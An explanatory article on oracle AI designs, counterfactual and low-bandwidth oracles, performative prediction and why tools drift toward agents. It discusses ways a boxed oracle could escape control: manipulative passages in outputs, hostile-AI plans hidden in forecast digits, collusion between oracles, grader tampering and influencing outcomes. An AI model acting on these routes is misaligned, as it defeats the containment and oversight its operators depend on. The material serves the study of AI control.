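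The same post explains how a time-bounded AI can fail. People confine it until a time T, reward it only for what happens before T, then switch it off and read its output. If the AI attaches even a little value to events after T, it can add a manipulative passage to its output without losing any of the reward it earned before T. People also can't safely watch it at work, because they might see something that makes them intervene before T. Armstrong accepted that the selective agent would have a motive from the start to manipulate people, but he expected it to answer honestly as long as they set the problem up so that honesty was more likely to succeed.

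### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle on a toy problem in which predictions partly bring themselves about. An oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company *i* makes 26 − *i*, so company 1 makes 25 and company 26 makes nothing. If people see the prediction, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

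$$\text{profit} = 0.7 \times (26 - i) + 0.6 \times \text{prediction}$$

Company 20 would make 6 without a published prediction. If the oracle publishes a prediction of 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low. The only prediction for this company that comes exactly true when people read it is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

If the designers graded the oracle on what happens after publication, an answer of 6 would score −(7.8 − 6)² = −3.24 and an answer of 10.5 would score a perfect 0. Retraining on published results would also move its predictions towards 10.5. After a prediction of 6, the actual figure would be 7.8. Predicting 7.8 would then produce 8.88, predicting 8.88 would produce about 9.53, and so on. By the time the predictions reached 10.5, every company's profit would be 75% above its unpublished level, and the oracle would look perfectly accurate.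 A counterfactual oracle gets 0 for answering 6 during an erasure and −20.25 for answering 10.5, so raising its answer above 6 would lower its score.

The oracle in the experiment is a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input is 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks the company it is asked about, and its output is a predicted profit. It gets feedback only in erased episodes, so Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its progress against the number of those episodes rather than the total number of questions.

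They drew two curves. One shows the mean squared error during erasures, when nobody sees the prediction, and it falls to zero. The other compares the predictions with the profits that companies make after publication, and it doesn't tend to zero. The rule for profits fixes where this second error should settle. Once the network has learned the unpublished profits exactly, a company with base profit *b* gets a prediction of *b* and makes 1.3*b*, so the miss is 0.3*b*. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared miss is

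$$0.09 \times \frac{0^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 25^2}{26} = 0.09 \times 212.5 \approx 19.1$$

This number is calculated from the rule, not read off the graph, but it fits Armstrong and O'Rourke's report that the error stays above zero. The number corresponds to a typical miss of about 4.4, on profits that range from 0 to 32.5.

The experiment confirms that a network trained on predictions nobody read learns to predict what happens when nobody reads them, even if the outcome is different when people do. It is weak evidence about safety, because the network has no escape answer available and no model of the investors, so it couldn't have manipulated anyone under any system of rewards. The case for safety depends on the derivation and its assumptions.

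### What an unread prediction is good for

For some purposes, a forecast of 6 is more useful than one of 7.8, even if the company goes on to make 7.8. A government that asks an oracle which disasters are coming wants predictions that people will then prove wrong by taking precautions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks. An oracle that picks the answer most likely to come true might not mention a dam that engineers would repair after reading the warning. A counterfactual oracle would report that the dam will fail, because it predicts what happens if nobody reads its report.

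The answer is also easy to interpret. According to Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, a counterfactual prediction describes what would have happened if people had not seen it. To interpret a self-confirming prediction, they would have to know how everyone responds to it and where those responses settle. For the 26 companies, this takes a line of algebra, but less regular responses may settle in more than one place. At the petrol station, either a reassuring or an alarming forecast could come true once drivers had read it.

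In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) takes a different approach to this problem. Heitzig argues that an oracle's influence is not itself a difficulty, because people consult oracles in order to be influenced. But many different reports may still hold once the oracle has announced them, and an oracle that picks one is in effect choosing what happens. Heitzig therefore works with oracles that report a set of values instead of a single one. Armstrong's method avoids the choice by asking about a world in which the oracle makes no announcement.

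Armstrong also showed in his 2019 post that the design doesn't need a reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had asked whether it would work with a sequence predictor, a program that reads a series of observations and predicts the next one. It will, if the operators add a special symbol to the record whenever they erase a prediction. The program then always predicts the next observation as though that symbol had just appeared. The operators can also get a second prediction without the symbol and compare the two. For company 20 the predictions would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap of 4.5 measures how much the oracle can change the outcome by predicting it.

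Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the mechanism in terms of ordinary machine learning. On this description, a counterfactual oracle is supervised learning with a strict rule about who may see the answers used for training. An erasure is a question that the operators pick at random for training. They pick it after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't tell training from real use and behave better during training. The label is the true value of *F*, which comes from the world without any influence from the oracle, and a simple program measures the distance between the label and the answer. Dai noted that Christiano had already proposed the same thing under the name "counterfactual oversight", as a way to train a system to predict what a human overseer would have told it to do.

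### Which questions a counterfactual oracle can take

The answers people read can only be as good as the grading of the erased answers. Someone who asks "will this medical treatment work?" must therefore be ready to test the treatment on real patients if the answer is erased, and to feed the result to the grading system. If they wouldn't run the test, the oracle has no result to predict and its answers are useless. The question also has to be precise enough for an automatic system to grade the answer.

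Within those limits the oracle can say a great deal. Operators can ask *m* questions at once and add up the scores:

$$R = I_E \sum_{j=1}^{m} S(F_j, o_j)$$

They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle names an outcome *x* and a probability *o*, and the scoring rule compares *o* with 1 if *x* happens and with 0 if it doesn't. Whichever outcome it names, the oracle does best by giving that outcome's true probability *p*, which earns an average score of *g(p)*. If *g* is increasing, naming a likelier outcome earns a higher average score. Suppose three firms have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of winning a contract. If *g(p)* = *p*², naming them earns average scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first firm.

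The operators must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Suppose they erase the first oracle's forecast of a share price, then publish a second oracle's forecast. If the first oracle foresees this, it will predict the price in a world where investors have read the second forecast, which restores the self-fulfilling loop through the second oracle. The operators want E(*F* | *E₁*, *E₂*), with both answers erased, but the first oracle gives E(*F* | *E₁*).

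A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested telling the oracle to assume that all later answers will go unread too, so that Alice could ask again. Armstrong thought this was possible but unattractive. If each answer has a probability ε of erasure, *n* erasures in a row have probability εⁿ, so at 1% the probability of three in a row is one in a million. The oracle would base every answer on that unlikely world, including how a frustrated Alice would act in it. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again.

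Making erasures rarer also slows training, because the oracle learns only from erasures. At a rate of 1%, collecting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the machine uses to work out its answer. People can then read every real answer, but presumably they must also trust that model to be right about erasures, which no longer happen in reality.

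### Choosing from a short list

People read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, and its reward depends on what happens next. To keep it safe, its designers limit it to a list of answers that could not lead to its release. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could persuade anyone to release it. To allow more general answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. If they are confident that messages of five bits (binary digits) are safe, the oracle can choose from 2⁵ = 32 answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave no method for finding the length of the shortest dangerous message, and the estimate has to hold for an oracle far more persuasive than any human.

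The reward must again be episodic, because an oracle rewarded over many questions could spell out a dangerous message one harmless piece at a time.

The list supplies half of the question and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose *L* contains the companies on a stock exchange, and people want to know which share will do best over the next week. They can use the reward

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

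where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r(o)* is evidently the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for picking the best performer, 0.75 for the second best, and 0 for the worst. A person can also do the grading by judgement. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its users are after without a stated formula, so people could ask for things that they would only recognise on seeing them.

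Because people read the answer before the week begins, it can change the result. The short list does nothing to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, so users have to avoid questions that invite them. The simplest safe questions are those where publishing the answer has no effect on the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allowed questions that are *top answer preserving*. They put a blank answer ∅ on the list, which stands for the oracle saying nothing, and required that

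$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o') \mid o = \varnothing\big) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\big)$$

A counterfactual oracle gives the answer that would be best if it stayed silent, while a low-bandwidth oracle gives the answer that is best once people hear it. The two give the same answer as long as speaking doesn't change which answer is best, though its other effects may be large.

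For example, suppose three shares would rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if the oracle said nothing. If a recommendation adds one percentage point to the named share's rise, only the first share would rise the most when named, so the question is top answer preserving. If a recommendation adds five points, the second share would rise by 8% when named and the third by 6%, and either would beat the first share's 5% without a recommendation. All three answers would then earn the full reward, so the oracle would be choosing the winner rather than predicting it, and we couldn't tell from the reward which share it would choose. Armstrong and O'Rourke regarded questions like this, where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, as the worst ones to ask.

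### Why two safe answers may not be safe together

A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. Designers who trust messages of up to five bits might consider asking one oracle for the first five and another for the last five. Each oracle would then choose from 32 harmless answers, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, one of which might be a message that gets both oracles released. Each oracle would get more reward by supplying its half of that message than by answering the question.

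The danger depends on whether people can grade the first half of an answer before they ask for the second. Suppose an engineer wants to find a leak somewhere in 1,024 sections of pipe. One oracle names a block of 32 sections. The engineer tests the pressure there, rewards the oracle and shuts it down before a second oracle picks a section within the block. The first oracle's reward is already final, so it has nothing to gain from what the second one says. But suppose the question is which of 1,024 combinations opens a lock. If nobody can tell that half of a combination is right until they have tried the whole, neither oracle has received its reward when someone reads the joined message, and the two can gain from it together. This design therefore works best for questions that people can split into small parts and check one part at a time.

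### What each design costs

| | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What people can ask | Anything that an automatic system can grade later; answers can be long | Questions whose possible answers fit on a short list; people may grade by judgement |
| What it assumes | Nobody reads erased answers or asks again; the oracle can't manipulate the grading; the reward is episodic | Every answer on the list is safe; answers don't combine into a dangerous message; the reward is episodic |
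| What safety costs | Some questions go unanswered; the answers describe a world where nobody read them | Each answer carries little information; predictions can still be self-fulfilling |

The two designs can sometimes handle the same problem in different ways. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of many research projects to fund. If it funded only the project that a low-bandwidth oracle named, it would have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed also funding another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

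In *Contest*, his 2019 call for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong gave a procedure for using a counterfactual oracle. A foundation commits that, if the oracle's answer is erased, it will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and then compare them. It asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. Presumably the oracle's choice is graded only if it is one of the two teams drawn, so with the million projects in Armstrong's example, useful feedback would be extremely rare.

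Either way, the foundation has to work out a complete grading procedure before it asks anything, and may have to pay for a project it chose at random. Armstrong acknowledged in the same post that users of these designs can't ask whatever they like, or have long discussions with the oracle to clarify what they mean. Karnofsky had valued his planner largely because a person who disliked its first suggestion could add a constraint and try again.

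## What technical problems did the oracle designs meet?

Armstrong and O'Rourke concluded that both of their designs were safe and useful, but Wei Dai thought that claim seemed wrong or misleading. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai's restatement of the first design, ends with a list of safety problems that the design doesn't solve, and other critics added more. Some of their objections concern the resources the designs would need, and others concern whether anyone could train a system that behaves as the mathematics assumes.

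### Learning from one answer in a hundred

A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased answers, so at an erasure rate of 1% it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 grades. If the questions are about share prices three months ahead, the first grade also takes three months to arrive. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that the operators also give up useful information. They find out how the other 99,000 forecasts turned out, but can't train on them without bringing back the self-fulfilling loop.

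Michaël Trazzi, who criticised the design in 2019, suspected that the oracle might learn the wrong thing as well as learn slowly. In the formal version, the oracle gets a reward of zero whenever people read its answer, so most of its record consists of zeros unrelated to accuracy. A commenter proposed leaving those episodes out of training. Trazzi agreed that this would work, and Armstrong and O'Rourke had done the same in the company experiment.

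The zeros probably slow learning more than they mislead the learner. In the example of the company that is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 8, the best forecast is 6. Suppose a simple learner compares the average rewards for answering 6 and 7. To separate the averages by two standard errors, it needs about 6,400 questions per answer if it ignores the zeros, and about 22,600 if it counts them.

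The best way to reduce the number of erasures needed is to train the oracle on historical data first, and then use erasures only to correct it as the world changes. This also helps with another of Trazzi's worries, that an untrained oracle gives almost random answers, most of which people read, and might hit on a message that frees it. The chance of that seems tiny, especially if the answer is a single number, because nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such a message. Pre-training doesn't remove the need for erasures entirely, and Dai warned that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly while it was still adjusting to a change.

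### A grader that nobody can tamper with

The oracle must not be able to influence its grader. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of Dai's post that a grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making the grader very hard to hack is therefore the old problem of boxing, in which people run a system that may be looking for ways to get around their precautions.

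Dai replied that the operators could keep the answer in a memory buffer and use a program that only measures its distance from the true outcome. This gives the oracle much less to attack than a human judge would. But Dai later saw a problem if training produces a system that tries to minimise the real distance between its forecast and the outcome. Such a system would gain nothing by corrupting the grader, but it could reduce the distance by changing the outcome. If it had forecast that a company would make a profit of 6 and could get out of its box, it would have a reason to make the company earn exactly 6.

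As long as containment works, a system that would influence the outcome if it could gives the same answers as one that only forecasts, so both get the same grades. The designers want a system that assumes it can't influence the outcome, even when it can. Dai called such a system "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

A simple grader therefore reduces the risk for questions with a numerical outcome, but it doesn't widen the range of questions the oracle can answer. Such an oracle still can't assess whether an essay on monetary policy is sound.

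### Answers about a world without the answer

Once people read an oracle's forecast, they are in a situation that its training didn't cover. The size of the resulting error depends on how many people read the forecast and how strongly they respond. For company 20 in the experiment, the forecast of 6 was 1.8 too low. Defenders replied that such errors are at least accidental, since an oracle that doesn't search for self-fulfilling answers has no incentive to make their effects large. That is reasonable for a forecast with few readers, but less so when all of a bank's depositors read a forecast about the bank.

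Rubi and Johannes looked for a more convenient imaginary world for the oracle to describe. If the oracle doesn't exist in that world, people there still want answers, so they build another oracle and ask that one. A world in which nobody can build oracles avoids this, but may be too unlike ours. They suggest that a world without AI might still produce useful research on alignment, but not good policies for delaying general AI. Operators also can't train an oracle on such a world, because they can't make even a few of their questions play out there.

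They also suggest a more practical version, in which the oracle predicts what would happen if people read a much simpler system's forecast instead of its own. Suppose a simple program forecasts 6 for company 20. The oracle then answers 7.8, because that is what the company makes after a published forecast of 6. When people read 7.8, the company makes 8.88, so the oracle's error is 1.08, compared with 1.8 for the simple program. Operators could presumably train this version by publishing the simple program's forecast whenever they erase the oracle's.

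Repeating the procedure cuts the error by 40% each time, but it also moves the answer towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid. So users have to choose how much accuracy to trade for independence from the oracle's influence. This trade-off is a permanent limit on the design, though it matters little when people only want a warning.

### Several oracles at once

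Armstrong and O'Rourke told operators never to put a question whose answer had been erased to a second oracle. The rule is easy to follow only if one organisation controls all the oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts as though nobody will read its own answer, but it accounts for people reading the other oracle's answer.

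In the company experiment, suppose two firms each publish a forecast for company 20, and investors who see only one forecast react to it as they would to any published forecast. When the first firm's forecast is erased, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × the second firm's forecast, and vice versa. If we ignore the rare cases where both forecasts are erased, both oracles can be right only if both answer 10.5. With independent erasures at 1%, the figure is about 10.4, so the two counterfactual oracles give almost exactly the self-fulfilling answer.

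The remedy is a shared lottery that erases every forecast at once, which brings both answers back to 6. One organisation could solve the problem this way for all its own oracles, but rival companies would have to agree to lose their forecasts at the same moments. Even a single operator has to be disciplined, because someone who badly wants an erased answer may rephrase the question and ask again.

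Armstrong also considered oracles that cooperate on purpose. In his example, each of two counterfactual oracles hides plans for a hostile AI in the last digits of its forecast. If people read the first forecast and build the AI, it rewards the second oracle, whose forecast they have erased, for having included such plans too. Let *c* be the accuracy that an oracle loses by hiding the plans, *g* its gain if the other's AI exists, and ε the chance that the other forecast is erased. The arrangement pays if

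$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g > \varepsilon\,c$$

At ε = 1%, the gain needs to be only about one ninety-ninth of the cost.

An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer has no reason to start such an arrangement, since its hidden plans can help only the other oracle. But it may join one if it can tell that the other oracle will include the plans whatever happens, because its best reply is then to include them too.

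Armstrong proposed an oracle that first works out how others would respond if it gave a harmless default answer, and then chooses its best answer to those responses. Another oracle then has nothing to gain from cooperating with it. He warned that this oracle would still have to detect others that only pretended to be committed, and that it would tend to design successors that reasoned differently. Nobody has shown how to train a network to follow such a rule, so deliberate cooperation between oracles remains an open problem.

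If low-bandwidth oracles answer one after another before any of them is graded, they can build a dangerous message out of harmless pieces. Armstrong thought that making them answer simultaneously would prevent this if each oracle considered only the effects of its own answers.

### Messages from a later AI

A reader raised a stranger possibility in 2019. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price two days ahead, and a hostile AI is going to take over the world tomorrow. If the operators erase the forecast, the AI will control both the share price and the grader by the time the forecast is graded. It can give the oracle a perfect score only if the last digits of the forecast contain a message that would get people to build the AI today. The oracle can include this message today by predicting what the AI would reward. Since people read 99 forecasts in 100, the message would nearly always reach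 them. Dai listed a similar risk, in which the hostile party could also be an existing unfriendly government.

The message could go back further than a day. A hostile AI would now fall within the forecast period of an oracle that ran yesterday and also forecast two days ahead, so that oracle could accept the same offer. Thirty oracles run a day apart could bring the takeover forward by a month.

Dai pointed out that the AI might not give anything up when the time comes. By then, the operators have erased the forecast and nobody has read the message, but the AI benefits only in the other case, where they didn't erase it. Decision theorists call this sort of choice *counterfactual mugging*, and they disagree about whether a rational agent would give anything up.

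Armstrong accepted that the problem was hard and had no clean solution, but he suggested several precautions. Operators could forecast only a few minutes ahead, which would leave an AI very little time to take over the world. They could instead agree on a date that no oracle's forecast period may cover, which would break the chain.

He also proposed rewarding the oracle continuously over a year, with much more weight on the early months, and cancelling the whole reward if people shut the oracle down. If each month counts half as much as the one before, the twelfth month carries about one four-thousandth of the total. A hostile AI that took over in that month could offer the oracle very little, and the oracle would risk the whole year's reward by helping it.

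These precautions make the risk small for short forecasts when no hostile AI is imminent. Armstrong noted that the chain can only hasten an AI that was coming anyway, although oracles that cooperate with one another might create one. But the risk grows as a hostile AI becomes more likely, which is when people would most want a good forecaster. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. If one of the listed options would stop the hostile AI, the oracle may do better by recommending another.

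### What would training produce?

Many of these objections depend on what a trained oracle is trying to do. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They mostly consider an oracle trained on historical data. Its predictions could not have affected those events, so a consequence-blind oracle and one that would exploit its influence make the same predictions and get the same scores during training. The two oracles start to differ only when people read their answers.

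Erasures don't fully remove this ambiguity. Their random timing ensures that the oracle behaves the same way whether or not an answer is graded, but that behavior may still be harmful. The oracle could put a manipulative detail in the last digits of every answer and barely lower its score.

Predicting an imaginary world doesn't make an oracle consequence-blind either. Rubi and Johannes compare such an oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person may still choose an answer that will impress their friends in the real world.

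An oracle can have a reason to influence people if it is not *myopic*, meaning that it cares about more than the question in front of it. An oracle that wants to maximise its total number of correct answers would prefer a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that wants to minimise its total error would prefer not to be asked any. Trazzi argued that even an oracle that is shut down after each answer has a reason to escape if it cares about the results of its successors, the nearly identical systems that will face similar questions later. The episodic reward is meant to prevent this, but the system may not pursue exactly what its designers reward.

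One commenter thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and wondered why anyone was discussing the alternative. Someone replied that myopia was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody could test for it.

The discussion under Dai's post gives some reason for optimism about gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on the current example. If a network were giving up accuracy now to get easier questions later, gradient descent should tend to remove that behaviour. Other training methods could encourage it. One participant imagined an algorithm that leaves a network alone when it succeeds and randomises all its parameters when it fails. After a long enough run, the surviving network would be one whose behaviour makes it succeed in future episodes too.

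Rubi and Johannes add that honesty may be simpler to learn. An honest oracle estimates the probabilities and reports them, whereas one that maximises its score must also calculate which report would score highest. During training, this extra calculation does not improve its score.

These are reasons to expect an oracle to behave well, but nobody has a method to ensure that it will or a test to confirm that it does. This objection seems to me the most serious, and it is also the least specific to oracles. Another critic complained that the designs rely on beating a superintelligence in "a game of engineering cleverness", and the reply was that this describes AI safety as a whole.

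### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Economists were discussing self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the discussion to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public's reaction can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon proved that accurate public forecasts can exist, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Their proofs used theorems about *fixed points*, but didn't show how to find one efficiently. A fixed point here is a forecast that is still right after everyone has reacted to it, such as 10.5 for company 20.

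Machine-learning researchers took up the problem under the name *performative prediction*. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, defined the *performative risk* of a model with parameters θ as its average loss on the data that appear once people are using it:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z; \theta)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and *D(θ)* is the distribution of data that the model brings about. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on those data, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk, because a different model would bring about different data.

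Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Forecasts for company 20 settle at 10.5 because raising the forecast by one unit raises the profit by only 0.6. If it raised the profit by 1.2, the error would grow by a fifth every round and the forecasts would never settle.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked how scoring rules meant to keep oracles honest work when a forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if the oracle publishes a forecast of 60%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.4 points. For a forecast *p* and a resulting true chance *q*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term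 measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true chance.

| Published forecast | True chance | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.2304 | 0.0036 | 0.2340 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.2176 | 0.0144 | 0.2320 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.2016 | 0.0324 | 0.2340 |

The best-scoring forecast is 80%, which is 12 points too high, because a forecaster gains more by making the event less uncertain than it loses by being wrong about it.

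Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, has cases in which the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the two almost never coincide. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are about 1.41 apart.

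For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with them might forecast badly where accuracy adds little to its score. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for events with three or more outcomes.

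Even an honest forecaster may be able to choose between several fixed points. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank.

They also found a partial solution. If training treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, as ordinary repeated retraining does, it can lead to honest forecasts without favouring whichever fixed point scores best. A counterfactual oracle has the same protection more directly, because nobody reads the answers it is graded on. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift (2024)* gives a statistical parallel in a system that predicts what would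 happen if nobody used it. Such a system doesn't minimise performative risk, but it is stable under certain conditions, because correctly designed retraining keeps recovering the same predictions.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast can match the death rate it leads to, because a forecast of 70% or lower leads to 90% mortality and a higher one leads to 20%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die.

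A counterfactual oracle would do much better in this case. It would forecast 90%, the patients would get extra care, and most would live. But getting feedback can do harm beyond delay, because nobody sees an erased forecast and the patient presumably goes without extra care. If 1% of forecasts were erased, ten of every thousand such patients would miss that care, and about seven more of them would die than if they had received it.

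Perdomo answered the old question of whether accurate forecasts are possible by showing that a learning algorithm can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even within many subgroups, and often about as easily as in ordinary machine learning. The algorithm may have to randomise. In the intensive care unit, it could forecast slightly under 70% five times in seven and slightly over 70% the rest of the time. About 70% of the patients would then die, so the forecasts would look accurate to anyone who didn't separate 69.9% from 70.1%. Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can explain none of the variation between cases, and can even have the highest performative risk of all the alternatives.

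Hudson's own proposal is to ask what would happen under each possible action. This fails with one forecaster, because nobody can grade a forecast about an action that the hospital didn't take. The forecaster does best by forecasting a 90% chance of death without extra care and a higher chance with it. Hudson uses two forecasters and gives each its own score minus the other's. Neither then gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, and if one gives a dishonest forecast about extra care, the other can raise its score by giving an honest one.

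Hudson proved that the decision-maker then chooses the best action if both forecasters know the true probabilities. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, this scoring also made the forecasts more accurate and the decisions better. The proof covers forecasters that care only about their scores, so two oracles that preferred release to a good score could still cooperate.

None of these results shows that either oracle design is impossible. The impossibility theorems concern forecasts that people read before the outcome is settled. They limit what a low-bandwidth oracle can reliably predict, but it can still handle questions whose outcome doesn't depend on its answer. A counterfactual oracle avoids the theorems as long as no other oracle supplies an answer when its own is erased. Both designs are expensive to train and suit a narrow range of questions, and no one yet knows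 whether training would produce the oracle that the proofs describe.

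## Why were tools expected to become agents?

The claim that tools become agents would apply even to an oracle with none of these technical problems. By 2018 people had given at least four different reasons for it: customers and competitors would favour agents, agents would learn better, a good enough planner would recommend its own release, and people would end up approving whatever a tool suggested. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they depend on different evidence, and an oracle's designers could address only some of them.

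### People want results, and a human check is slow

Gwern Branwen gave the fullest version of the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It goes roughly like this:

1. People use AI to get things done, and want advice only as a means to that.
2. A person who has to approve each action slows the process down, and may also make the result worse.
3. The better the AI becomes, the more this costs.
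4. Where firms or armies compete, those that remove the person beat those that don't.
5. So agents will replace tools, unless the agents are considerably worse in some other way.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A traveller who asks for the best route to the airport would usually prefer to be taken there.

For the next two, Branwen relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part originally takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

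$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose human review takes half the time a trading firm spends on each decision and software takes the other half, so *p* = 0.5. Even with infinitely fast software, the firm would trade only 1/0.5 = 2 times as fast. To go any faster, it would have to shorten or remove the review.

The law also explains why the temptation grows. Suppose a program needs 90 minutes to draw up a plan, a person needs 10 minutes to check it, and the program then gets faster:

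| Program's time | Total with the check | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 12.1 times |

The person works just as quickly and carefully in the last row as in the first, but has become the main obstacle.

Amdahl's law is about how long one decision takes, though, and many organisations care more about how many decisions they can make. A hospital that wants a thousand scans checked can have ten doctors work at once. A rival that drops the doctors' checks would save their wages but wouldn't gain a twelvefold lead. So the argument is strongest where a decision loses its value within seconds.

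Trading is the obvious example, and Yudkowsky had mentioned it in 2012 when he wrote about the drawbacks of human advice. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling general AI, predicted that traders would adopt most advances towards general AI, because even investors with longer horizons gain by acting before their competitors and by drawing on more kinds of knowledge.

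In 2012 a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala took this to suggest that some companies will hand control to software despite the risk of enormous losses. The case is fair evidence about companies risking their own money, but weaker evidence about risks to everyone else, because those would also concern regulators and courts.

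Armed forces face similar time limits. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the US military wanted to move from having a person "in the loop", who must order each attack, to having one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Operators of some missile defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's choice. But those systems follow fixed routines in a predictable setting, so they are more like fast automatic triggers than general planners.

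Branwen pointed to a shortage of people as well as time. The US Air Force had trouble recruiting and keeping enough drone pilots, and there were signs that the workload was making their control of the drones a formality. By 2019, after assurances that the military would never use fully autonomous drones, Pentagon papers discussed weapons that people could audit only after the fact.

Chess illustrates the other half of the second premise, that a person can make the result worse. In advanced chess, each side is a team of humans and computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the programs did most of the playing, and people, often not grandmasters, chose among their suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People's main remaining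 job was to prepare openings.

But chess has an agreed goal, so a person who doesn't help the program win more games contributes nothing. Someone who checks a plan to reorganise a hospital is also there to notice if the program has pursued the wrong goal, and chess results don't measure that contribution. Branwen's comparison with airline pilots has a related weakness. Human error causes most air accidents, but accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

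Commercial pressure can also change a tool without giving it any new way to act. YouTube's recommender only lists videos, and a person decides what to click. YouTube replaced a version that predicted the viewer's next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for what a recommendation leads to later. Branwen quotes the lead researcher as saying in 2019 that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state" and was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Both versions look like tools to the viewer, but the second is much more like the planner that shows a nonexistent traffic jam, because it is rewarded for the effects of what it displays.

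Branwen suspected the same of Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. Google presumably tests variations on its users and keeps the ones that bring in more traffic or advertising. The service as a whole then learns from its effects on drivers, which is why Branwen called it a "secret agent". By that standard, most large commercial websites are agents, so the label may be too broad to be useful. Still, the YouTube case shows that a display-only interface doesn't stop a company from optimising for influence.

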